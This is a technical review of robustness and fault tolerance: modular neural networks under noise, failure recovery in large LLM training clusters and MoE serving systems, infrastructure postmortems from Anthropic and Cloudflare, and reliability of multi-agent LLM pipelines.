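Researchers can also vary a network's wiring while keeping its size the same. *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2024) and *Communication in modular robotic motor control* (Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) compare modular networks with single networks that have about as many parameters. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) compares identical networks trained in two ways, only one of which made them modular.

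| Study | Task | Disturbance | More robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamidi and colleagues | Remembering recent digits | Noise in the connections | Modular |
| Hamidi and colleagues | Remembering recent digits | Changes to how fast neurons respond | Single |
| Li and colleagues | Controlling two simulated arms | Noise in the muscle commands | Modular |
| Qian and colleagues | Computing four unrelated functions | Noise in the neurons' activity | Modular, given enough training data |

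In the digit task, a network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the last N digits contain an odd number of ones. Hamidi and colleagues built the modular network by adding a module of 5 to 20 neurons for each new value of N, and each module passed its activity to the next. The modular network withstood noise in its connections better than the single network, though versions with five neurons per module were more fragile than those with larger modules. The links between modules were more fragile than the connections inside them, and the last modules in the chain were affected most because errors from all the earlier modules carried over to them.

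The advantage may not come from modularity alone, because the modular network also froze each finished module before adding the next, while the single network kept retraining all its connections as the task grew harder.

Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. Their controllers moved one simulated arm to a target and held the other steady, with noise that grew with the strength of each muscle command. Two separate modules succeeded 87.6% of the time on average and a single network 68.9%, with 69,900 parameters in each case. At the highest noise level, however, the single network's success rate recovered. It seems to have learned to keep its commands weak, which kept the noise low, and it failed again when the researchers pushed the arm harder.

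The timing of messages between the modules also affected the success rate, which was 88.8% when messages arrived after a delay but only 77.5% when they arrived immediately, worse than with no messages at all. Li and colleagues suggest that the delay stops each module from depending too closely on the other's current state. If so, the looser coupling made the system more reliable, but they did not test this directly. They also switched off one module at a time to see whether the two had taken on different jobs. The results were inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the gain from having two modules depended on specialisation.

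### Robustness that costs parameters

In a follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) gave all the modules the same internal wiring. They compared training each link between modules directly with training a small extra network to generate the links, which took far fewer trainable parameters.

Networks that solved more of the task per trainable parameter tended to be less robust to noise in their links. With direct training, the number of parameters grows with the square of module size, so going from 20 to 80 neurons per module multiplies it by about 16. The larger modules were more robust, which Hamidi and colleagues attributed to their greater redundancy. Generating the links gave a better trade-off between parameter efficiency and robustness than training them directly, and networks with small modules were more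 robust when their links were generated.

The test probably exaggerates the benefit of larger modules. It fixes the total amount of noise in a set of links, so each link in an 80-neuron module gets about a quarter as much noise as each link in a 20-neuron module. The study did not compare modular networks with a single undivided one, so the trade-off it found is between different kinds of modular network.

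### Noise that produces modules

Specialisation can result from training for robustness as well as threaten it. Qian and colleagues gave a small network four inputs and trained it to compute a separate function of each. Ordinary training mixed the inputs throughout the network. When the researchers added noise to each neuron during training, in proportion to its activity, the network split into four separate channels. Noise of the same size in every neuron did not have this effect.

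The reason is that mixing relies on cancellation, which a network with separate channels does not need. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to an output because of an irrelevant input and another part subtracts 5. The output is correct as long as both parts are exact. If each is off by a random 10%, the typical error is about 0.7, even though that input should have had no influence.

Qian and colleagues then replaced the noise with a penalty in the training objective. The penalty is a sum over all connections of the squared weight multiplied by a measure of the activity of the neuron that feeds the connection. This also produced modules, and the networks tolerated noise better than those trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights. The benefit appeared only with enough training data, at about the amount needed for modules to form. That amount grew exponentially with the number of separate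 functions, which could make the method impractical for complicated tasks.

The timing suggests that the modules caused the robustness, but the penalty would probably have helped even without them, because it is derived from a formula for the damage this kind of noise does. The study did not test the loss of neurons. Dropout prepares a network for such losses, and Qian and colleagues found that it also encouraged modular wiring. A network can therefore separate unrelated jobs and still spread each job over several neurons.

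### When separate modules do separate jobs

As Béna and Goodman found in 2021 with their two-part digit network, modular wiring does not by itself make modules specialise. The two halves had to exchange only one bit of information, namely whether their digit was odd or even. Each half had 100 neurons, so up to 10,000 connections could run in each direction. If p is the fraction of these that exist, a standard measure of modularity is

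Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two isolated halves. By two of their three measures, the halves began to specialise only when p was below 0.01, or fewer than 100 connections each way. By the other, specialisation increased substantially once p was below about 0.11. A network with 18% of the possible connections has a Q of about 0.35 and looks distinctly modular, but its halves can still do largely the same work.

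Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that specialisation was weak when the two digits tended to match, since identifying one then helped to identify the other. When both modules received both digits, they divided the work only if each was too small to recognise both digits alone, while larger modules learned overlapping tasks.

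That overlap is unintentional redundancy that could protect a network against the loss of a module, and tight resources remove it. But Béna and Goodman removed modules to measure specialisation, not to compare how well different designs tolerate that loss, so the protective effect is an inference.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained to keep the information in two groups of neurons distinct. The groups took on different functions before their wiring became modular.

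All these modular networks are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of parameters. The network that Qian and colleagues used for their main task had about 2,300 connection weights, and the arm controllers had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The mechanisms, such as cancellation that noise disrupts, should not depend on size, but the thresholds may well. A large model has far more neurons to spare but also far more to learn, so these experiments cannot predict how sparse the links between its modules would have to be for the modules to specialise.

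## Failures and recovery in training clusters and serving systems

Parts fail every day in large computing clusters, so their operators have records of real failures as well as experimental results. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours.

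| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on internal (PCIe) connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating system faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
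| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| Other or unknown | 20 | 2.9% |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The job still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training, because software usually found the faulty server, removed it and restarted the job from a checkpoint.

The 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption took much more work. Engineers traced all of them to seven servers, fewer than 0.2% of the total, after investigations lasting from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters, all neighbours in a single expert, had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Each server held a known part of the model, so the engineers could identify the faulty one from the position of the damage. Specialisation helped with diagnosis here, because if every server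 had held the same parameters, the position of the damage would not have shown which one was faulty.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a different mix of problems across 778,135 jobs over three months. Errors from CUDA, the software that runs programs on GPUs, made up 36.1% of incidents. Another 17.3% were deliberate restarts to change code or data, and 9.9% were hangs, in which a job stops making progress without reporting an error. Only 0.3% were GPU memory errors, the top cause at Meta.

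The two logs are hard to compare because Meta recorded interruptions to one very large job and classified them mostly by component, while ByteDance recorded incidents in jobs of all sizes and classified them by symptom. A symptom such as a CUDA error can come from broken hardware or a programming mistake. In jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues attributed 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses to user code, but 21 of 26 hangs to infrastructure.

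Faults that produce a clear error message are fairly easy to handle. ByteDance's engineers typically detected them within about a minute and located the source in 2 to 15 minutes. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose, and one case of silent corruption took over eight hours of stress testing. When the system can't identify the faulty machine quickly, it removes a whole group of suspects and replaces them with standby machines that have already been checked. This idles some healthy machines but lets training resume sooner. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

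### The arithmetic of tight coupling

In synchronous training, one failed GPU stops all the others. If failures come every T minutes and each recovery takes R minutes, the useful share of the time is

(T − R) / T.

With more GPUs, T falls roughly in inverse proportion to their number, because any of them can cause a failure. R grows because the GPUs have to set up their connections again, which takes longer when there are more of them. In Meta's tests, this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

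Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover. That leaves only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for useful work.

This result depends heavily on the failure rate, which is uncertain. At the rate in Meta's own log, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and the useful share would be 80%. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from an earlier Meta job to project one failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs, which would make the useful share 67% with the same recovery time. It is unclear why the 18-minute estimate is so much shorter.

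The formula's 44% is also optimistic because it leaves out the time a job spends after a restart repeating the steps it had completed since the last checkpoint.

### Letting the other replicas continue

A large training cluster usually holds several complete copies of the model, called replicas, each trained on a different share of the data. After each step, corresponding GPUs in all the replicas add up their gradients, so the replicas make the same update and stay identical. The cluster therefore has plenty of redundancy, but ordinary synchronous training makes little use of it, because every replica stops when one loses a GPU.

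Meta's Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP) lets the healthy replicas carry on. In the full-scale test, 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each trained a model with several trillion parameters. A step normally took about 20 seconds. Recovery works as follows:

1. If a replica stops responding for 60 seconds, the others drop it and repeat any unfinished step without it.
2. They continue training with eleven twelfths of the usual data per step. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement GPU and restarts.
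3. Suppose it is ready to rejoin when the others are about to begin step 100. It copies the model's state at the end of step 99 from them while they compute step 100.
4. At the end of step 100, the returning replica contributes a gradient of zero, which leaves the sum unchanged. It then applies the same update as the others, so all 12 begin step 101 with identical weights.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises the useful share from 44% to 80%. In each 18-minute cycle, they assume 8 minutes with all 12 replicas, 3 minutes in which everything stops, and 7 minutes with 11 replicas:

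(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 0.80.

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, apparently by mistake, since that would give 68%.)

The researchers measured a longer stall than the assumed three minutes. Training stopped for about three minutes after the failure and for about another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. Two fixes should each save about 45 seconds and bring the total down to about three minutes, but they had not yet repeated the test at full scale. With the measured stalls, the useful share would be about 72%.

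Most of the remaining loss still comes from coupling between replicas. In the 80% calculation, stalls that affect every replica lose 3 minutes of training per cycle, while the absence of one replica loses the equivalent of 0.6 minutes of full training.

With smaller replicas, each failure would remove less capacity, but every replica has to store the whole model and the optimiser's data. Salpekar and colleagues chose 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the data from GPU memory to the servers' ordinary memory.

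They also tested whether frequently losing replicas harms the model. They trained MoE models with three billion active parameters on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed replicas. Even when three replicas were missing for thousands of steps, the final models showed no distinguishable difference in quality, although training fluctuated for a while. The full-scale run was too short to test this.

FT-HSDP handles a replica that stops responding much better than one that sends wrong numbers. Wan and colleagues warn that a single corrupted gradient can contaminate every worker's update. Averaging diluted many of the errors in the injection experiments, but a large enough error can still get through, and the exchange that keeps the replicas identical then damages them all in the same way.

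SPARe uses extra computation to avoid losing any data from a training step. Suppose GPU groups A, B and C normally process data shares 1, 2 and 3, respectively. SPARe also gives each group a backup share, with share 2 going to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. If A fails, C also processes share 1, so the update stays the same.

The full SPARe scheme can hold many more backup shares per group, and it reorders them after failures to limit the extra work. Lee and colleagues found that it needed about two to three times the normal computation, even with 20 copies of each share. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, it cut training time by 40–50% compared with full replication. But doubling the computation halves the useful output, so SPARe looks less attractive than FT-HSDP at 100,000 GPUs if the 80% estimate holds. Lee and colleagues designed SPARe for clusters where a restart can take longer than the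 usual time between failures.

### Learners that do not wait for each other

Healthy replicas in FT-HSDP still have to exchange gradients after every step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The system, developed at Google, divides a cluster into "learners", each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. A central program called the syncer combines the learners' work.

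Each learner trains at its own pace. The system divides the model's weights into 24 fragments and synchronises one fragment per step, so each fragment gets an update every 24 steps. For the fragment whose turn it is:

1. Each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since its last update, and continues training.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. This quorum was just one learner in most experiments. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer for others to join, which the researchers call a grace window.
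3. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported and measures how far each has moved from the last shared version.
4. It combines these changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and applies the result to the shared version.
5. It sends out the new fragment. Each learner replaces its own version when the new one arrives, usually a couple of steps later.

The weight of each learner is

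tokens × (tokens / steps).

Suppose learner A processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps, while learner B, which had lost half its chips, processed 12 million in the same number of steps. Each learner's weight is its number of tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions. A's weight is 24 × 1 = 24 and B's is 12 × 0.5 = 6, so A counts four times as much. The second factor reduces B's influence because each of its steps used less data.

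Douillard and colleagues simulated failures in clusters of different sizes and measured goodput, the share of the cluster's capacity that goes into useful training.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One elastic learner | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 4 decoupled learners | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| 8 decoupled learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
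| 16 decoupled learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

An elastic learner can drop the section of the cluster with the failed chip and continue on the rest, but it must pause to reconfigure. A single learner on 2.4 million chips pauses so often that it achieves only 40%. With sixteen learners, each has 150,000 chips and fails about as often as a cluster of that size, so their 86% is close to the 88% for one elastic learner on 150,000 chips.

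These figures assume that each chip fails once a year, which means a failure somewhere in the largest cluster every 13 seconds. Meta's log implies about one interruption per GPU every nine or ten years. The simulated failure rate per chip is therefore roughly ten times higher than Meta's, and the advantage would be smaller at Meta's rate. The real training runs used only thousands of chips, and the researchers imitated larger clusters by reducing the data per step whenever simulated chips failed.

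The system trades consistency for this availability. At any moment, the learners have slightly different weights, and one that returns after a failure may rejoin with an outdated model and optimiser data. The result also depends on the order in which messages arrive, so the researchers log events to make runs exactly repeatable. Every learner depends on the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors that the researchers expect to be highly reliable.

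The inconsistency did little harm to the models tested. A five-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, with failures simulated for a 1.2-million-chip cluster, averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on vision tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for conventional training without failures. Results for an MoE model with 2.8 billion active parameters were similarly close. The largest model in the study had nine billion parameters, so these results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

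Learners that are too independent can do much worse. In another experiment, eight learners ran on two types of chip, so they worked at different speeds.

| When the syncer proceeded | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| After one learner reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one learner reported, plus a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

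Without the grace window, most updates included only one learner. The chips were always busy, but the model learned less. Waiting briefly for the other learners restored almost all the lost quality without leaving any chips idle. Goodput alone can therefore overstate the benefit of looser coupling.

### Eight configurations on the same GPUs

Clusters differ so much that it is hard to tell from separate companies' reports which design handles failures best. Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FAILBENCH*, compared eight training configurations on the same eight GPUs, killing one worker process in each with no recovery mechanism in place.

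Six configurations stopped completely when a worker failed. In two, every worker had a full copy of the model, and the workers combined their gradients through a ring or a tree of connections. In a third, a pipeline, each worker held a different set of layers. All three stopped because the remaining workers were waiting for a message from the failed one, so having identical copies did not keep training going. Specialisation matters more during recovery, when someone has to replace what the failed worker held.

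The other two configurations continued training. In one, a central server collected gradients from seven workers and used those that arrived within five seconds. Training slowed by 13.65%, close to the one-seventh that the missing worker had contributed. In the other, called gossip training, each worker averaged its weights only with its neighbours.

| Configuration | Images per second before | Images per second after |
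|---|---|---|
| Ring, synchronous | 2,279 | 0 |
| Central server, asynchronous | 227 | 196 |
| Gossip | 85 | 101 |

Gossip training processed more images after a worker crashed, because that worker's neighbours had fewer partners to wait for. The increase varied widely between runs, and learning was not measurably faster.

The ring was about ten times as fast as the asynchronous server before the crash, and 27 times as fast as gossip. It could therefore be down for most of the day and still process more images than either. Much of that gap may come from the communication software, since the ring used a fast GPU library and the two crash-tolerant configurations used slower network connections, so loosely coupled systems may not have to be this slow. Still, the comparison shows that crash tolerance is a poor reason to choose a much slower system when crashes are rare.

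The configurations that stopped took about ten minutes to detect the crash because they used PyTorch's default timeout. When Aljbab and Barrak set the ring's timeout to 30 seconds, detection took 30 seconds.

Backup copies did not guarantee recovery. In exploratory runs, each worker's state was stored on two others so that a copy would survive if two workers crashed at once. When two were deliberately crashed, the ring still halted because the survivors could not rebuild their communication group.

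The benchmark is better evidence about which designs stop after a failure than about how fast they recover. Aljbab and Barrak observed recovery or continued training in only 10 of 133 workable combinations of configuration, recovery method and failure pattern. They estimated the others, mostly from the time needed to move saved data. In the asynchronous configuration, they killed a worker but did not test the loss of the central server, which is a single point of failure.

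### When experts live on different machines

Serving a model means running it to answer users' requests. If each machine has its own copy of the model, losing a machine only reduces capacity. But the largest MoE models don't fit on one GPU, so operators spread the experts over dozens of GPUs, which is called expert parallelism. At every MoE layer, each GPU sends its tokens' vectors to the GPUs that hold their chosen experts and waits for the results.

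When a model needs several servers at once, a failure in any one of them can interrupt it. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026) cite an average uptime of 99.5% per server in *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON*. If a model needs 40 such servers and they fail independently, all 40 are working only 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, of the time.

*Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems when one GPU fails. The other GPUs keep trying to communicate with it. Some experts may have no surviving copy, which leaves the model incomplete. And each GPU saves time by replaying a sequence of operations that the software recorded for the original set of machines. Existing systems respond by restarting everything.

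Their system, EEP, repairs these problems separately while the service stays loaded:

- Each GPU has a table of the others. If one doesn't respond within a second, the software marks it as inactive and skips it.
- EEP assigns the lost experts to surviving GPUs. It copies them from another GPU where possible, or from backups in the servers' ordinary memory.
- The recorded operations look up addresses in tables that stay in the same place. EEP can therefore change the tables' contents without making a new recording.
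- The replacement GPU starts up by itself and joins only when it is ready.

Sun and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, by killing one GPU process. The service paused for 11 seconds, ran at reduced capacity, and paused for another 8 seconds when the replacement joined. (More detailed measurements in the paper put the second pause at 4 seconds.) Throughput returned to 95% of normal within 52 seconds. A full restart took the service offline for 348 seconds.

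Neither pause was longer than 21 seconds, even when 16 GPUs were lost at once. The backups took about 167.5 GB of memory on each of four servers, and throughput without failures stayed within 4.4% of a conventional system's. This protection needs fewer resources than running a second copy of the service, but requests in progress when the system crashes fail, and users must resend them.

### Other ways to recover a serving system

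*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that also avoids a full restart. Zhang and colleagues' Tarragon goes further by separating the machines that run attention from those that run experts, so that a failure in one group does not have to stop the rest.

| System | Model | Full restart or baseline | Live recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEP | DeepSeek-V3 | 348 seconds | 11 seconds, then 8 seconds |
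| ReviveMoE | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| Tarragon | Mixtral-8x7B | About 64 seconds | 0.3–0.4 seconds |

The table doesn't rank the systems, because their hardware, models and baselines differ. Huawei's 83.1-second restart, for example, used a saved version of the compiled program, which would have taken 12.9 minutes to compile from scratch.

Tarragon runs attention and experts on separate machines, which lets it handle their failures differently. Experts store nothing between tokens, so if an expert machine fails, Tarragon can send the same vectors to a spare copy of the expert, held in unused GPU memory on another machine. Attention machines store intermediate results for every conversation, and these are lost if the machine fails, so Tarragon continually saves copies elsewhere.

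Zhang and colleagues' cost model shows why saving them matters. In a conventional system with separate attention and expert machines, restarting a worker took 18.5 seconds, and each of Mixtral's 32 layers took about 0.85 milliseconds per new token. If an attention machine fails after 1,000 tokens, repeating the lost work takes

1,000 × 32 × 0.00085 = 27 seconds,

for a total of about 46 seconds. A failed expert machine needs only the restart and a tiny amount of repeated work, however long the answer is. Separating the two jobs therefore makes recovery easier, because each gets the kind of protection it needs.

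To recover a lost conversation, ReviveMoE instead adds the tokens generated so far to the original prompt and has another machine process them together. This doesn't require continuous saving, but the new machine has to recompute the results the first one had stored.

When Huawei's system loses experts, it uses spare copies if they exist. Otherwise, it can turn an attention chip into an expert chip by loading the missing weights from disk, which brings the total recovery time to about 53 seconds and reduces attention capacity.

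The last option is to do without the missing experts and have the router choose the next best ones. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on ten tests, removing the experts that each test used most. With one in 32 experts gone, the average score fell only from 68.3% to 68.1%. With one in eight gone, the average was 66.3%, but accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell from 64.1% to 54.0%. With half gone, GSM8K accuracy fell to 11.1%.

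In a system with 32 expert chips, losing one chip would remove about 1/32 of the experts, so continuing without them looks reasonable. It is riskier if the chip holds a super expert. DeepSeek-R1, a close relative of DeepSeek-V3, needed its super experts for long reasoning, which Li and colleagues did not test. Operators usually copy the busiest experts to balance the load, so Li and colleagues warn that rarely used experts may have no spare.

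All three systems mainly address machines that fail outright, so a machine that returns wrong results on time could remain in service indefinitely. Sun and colleagues exclude silent corruption, and Li and colleagues say their system does not yet detect machines that merely slow down.

### Two failures without a broken machine

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic blamed three infrastructure bugs for intermittent drops in the quality of Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, caused odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

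According to Anthropic, as quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one of the problems affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September. The routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August, according to Briefly's summary of the incident.

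The servers kept answering, and these accounts do not suggest that any component was lost, so a system that watches for crashes would have had nothing to repair. Routing can cause this kind of failure only when servers are not interchangeable, much as a customer-support request gets a poor answer when it is sent to the wrong specialist model.

Hardware diversity probably made the bugs behind Claude's performance issues harder to find. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the service ran on three hardware platforms, and that the problems at first looked like normal variation in performance. Different platforms are less likely to share every fault, but they give engineers more combinations to check. Because the three bugs overlapped in time, users could have quite different experiences of the same model.

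Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025. Its Bot Management system estimates whether a request comes from a person or a program, using a "feature file" that lists the signals it relies on. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in a database's permissions, which caused the database to write duplicate entries into the file and double its size.

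According to the company's post-mortem, quoted in Willison (2025), it then sent the file to every machine in its network. The file was now larger than the software's size limit, and the software crashed when it read it. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, adds that the limit was hard-coded and that the crash took down the software that routes traffic.

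This was a common-cause failure. Cloudflare's machines could replace one another after an ordinary breakdown, but they all received the same bad file. Sending the file to a few machines first, or returning to the previous version after a crash, would probably have limited the damage.

The outage also depended on how the parts interacted. A database change affected a file, the file exceeded a size limit in another program, and the resulting problem in bot detection stopped ordinary traffic. An engineer looking at the database change or the size limit alone could have found it reasonable.

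Interaction between parts was therefore the main cause of Cloudflare's outage and probably of at least the routing problem at Anthropic. But two post-mortems can't show how common such failures are, because companies have little reason to publish one about a crash that software fixed in minutes. Meta's log is less selective because it covers every unexpected interruption to a job, and most of those began with hardware. Even so, a fault in one GPU could halt 32,000 only because the others in the job had to wait for it.

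## Teams of specialised agents and redundant models

Developers often split a task among several language-model agents, each with a set role. A planner might break the task into steps, a worker carry them out with tools such as a web browser, a verifier check the results, and a final agent write the answer. The agents may all run on the same model, in which case only their instructions and tools make them specialists. They pass work to each other in messages, mostly in ordinary language.

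In a chain like this, each agent relies on what the one before it sent. If four agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and none of them catches another's mistakes, the chain succeeds only 81% of the time. A verifier should improve on that, but only if it notices the mistakes. These can be harder to detect than a damaged network packet, which software can identify by its checksum, because an agent's message can lack a crucial fact and still read perfectly well.

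### When messages between agents fail

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged the messages between agents and left the agents themselves alone. They ran 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, with three models and three layouts:

- In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
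- In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- The flat layout is the sequential chain with one addition, a direct link that carries the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

When a fault occurred, flat teams still succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The gap is this wide largely because five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, which is the step that the direct link bypasses.

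A second experiment compared the effects of losing a message at three stages. The table gives success rates for one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on website administration tasks that the team completed when nothing went wrong.

| Layout | Request to the worker lost | Tool's result lost | Worker's evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
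| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

Across all tasks and models, the direct link raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the message carrying the evidence was lost, and by less than one point when the loss came at an earlier stage. If lost messages were spread evenly over the three stages, the average benefit would be about 22 points. The link helps only if it already holds the information that the failed path was carrying. If the request never reaches the worker, neither path has any evidence to deliver.

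Some teams recovered from an early loss by getting the information again. In 110 of the sequential and hierarchical runs in which a tool's result went missing, the worker was still browsing the site at the time. It later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which it received no other table all failed.

Switching to the flat layout also rescued more failed runs (19–27%) than switching to another of the three models (at most 4.5%).

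The success rates reflect somewhat harsh scoring, because some tasks required the final agent to receive the right evidence as well as give the right answer. One run gave a correct answer, and a user might not have noticed anything wrong, but it counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence never reached the final agent.

Silent failures, which raise no alarm when the fault occurs, are more worrying. They made up about a fifth of the failures with complete records. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent, but the complete loss of the worker's evidence never caused a silent failure. The direct link prevented many obvious failures but hardly affected silent ones, which occurred in 16.6% of flat runs and 17.6% of sequential runs.

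Zhou and colleagues then tried two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and ignores duplicates, and the other checks the evidence and fetches it again if something is missing or inconsistent. The first fixed 67.9% of the 106 failures and the second fixed the remaining 32.1%, with no overlap. Fetching the evidence again worked only while at least one path was free of the fault. When the same fault hit every path, none of the 18 runs in either layout succeeded, with or without protection.

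*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that seems to conflict with these results. In it, hierarchical oversight coped better with faulty agents than flat discussion among peers did. But the two experiments use "hierarchical" and "flat" to mean different things. In the later experiment, the hierarchical teams that did so badly had only one path from worker to supervisor, and the flat teams were a chain with a bypass, not a group of peers. A label such as "flat" is therefore a poor guide to how a team will cope with a fault.

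### How errors grow under different forms of coordination

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a broader study by Google researchers and colleagues, compared single agents with four kinds of team without injecting any faults. Each had the same tools and roughly the same computing budget. The study covered six sets of tasks and nine models from 2025, for a total of 260 configurations.

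The best-known result is an "error amplification" factor, which is 1 for a single agent.

| Kind of team | How the agents work together | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each works alone, and the system joins their outputs | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | They debate with one another | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them, and they also exchange some messages | 5.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator directs them and combines their work | 4.4 |

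Kim and colleagues estimated these amplification factors from the text that the agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figure of 17.2 therefore does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. Independent teams completed 37.0% of tasks and single agents 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. In the statistical model of the results, the amplification factor did not significantly predict success once the other measures of coordination were included.

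The independent teams' outputs were concatenated without voting or comparison, so nothing in the design could have removed an error. Their results therefore do not show that redundancy fails.

The requirements of the task mattered more. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. Messages between the agents used up computation that they needed for the task.

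Across all six sets of tasks, using a team had almost no effect on average (−0.3%). Adding agents tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Newer models exceed that rate on more tasks, so fewer tasks may now benefit from a team.

The study shows this variation better than it explains it. A simple statistical model using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36% of the variation in configurations not used to fit it. The full version, which included detailed measurements of coordination, accounted for only 37%.

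Interchangeable agents may have more ways to recover than agents with separate jobs. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss chess problems for several rounds. In each round, every agent had a fixed probability of giving a random answer. The groups still performed much better than a single agent as that probability rose, and groups with more agents and more links generally tolerated the errors better. But random answers are the easiest kind of error to outvote, because they seldom match.

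### Tripling one agent in a real pipeline

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied three-way voting to one agent in a working pipeline that looks up a chemical's official hazard statements. The first agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency website. The second turns the page into images, and the third, called the safety agent, reads the hazards from them.

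They used three copies of the safety agent, each running a different model, and kept every hazard that at least two copies reported. They then ran this setup ten times on each of nine substances.

| Safety agent | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90 | 30 |
| Vote of all three | 90 | 1 |

The vote masked 36 of the 37 individual failures, but GPT-5-mini alone did slightly better. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a redundant system with its best member, because a designer who decides against redundancy still has to choose one agent. That advice assumes the designer knows which agent is best, and a designer who had picked Qwen would have seen a third of the runs fail.

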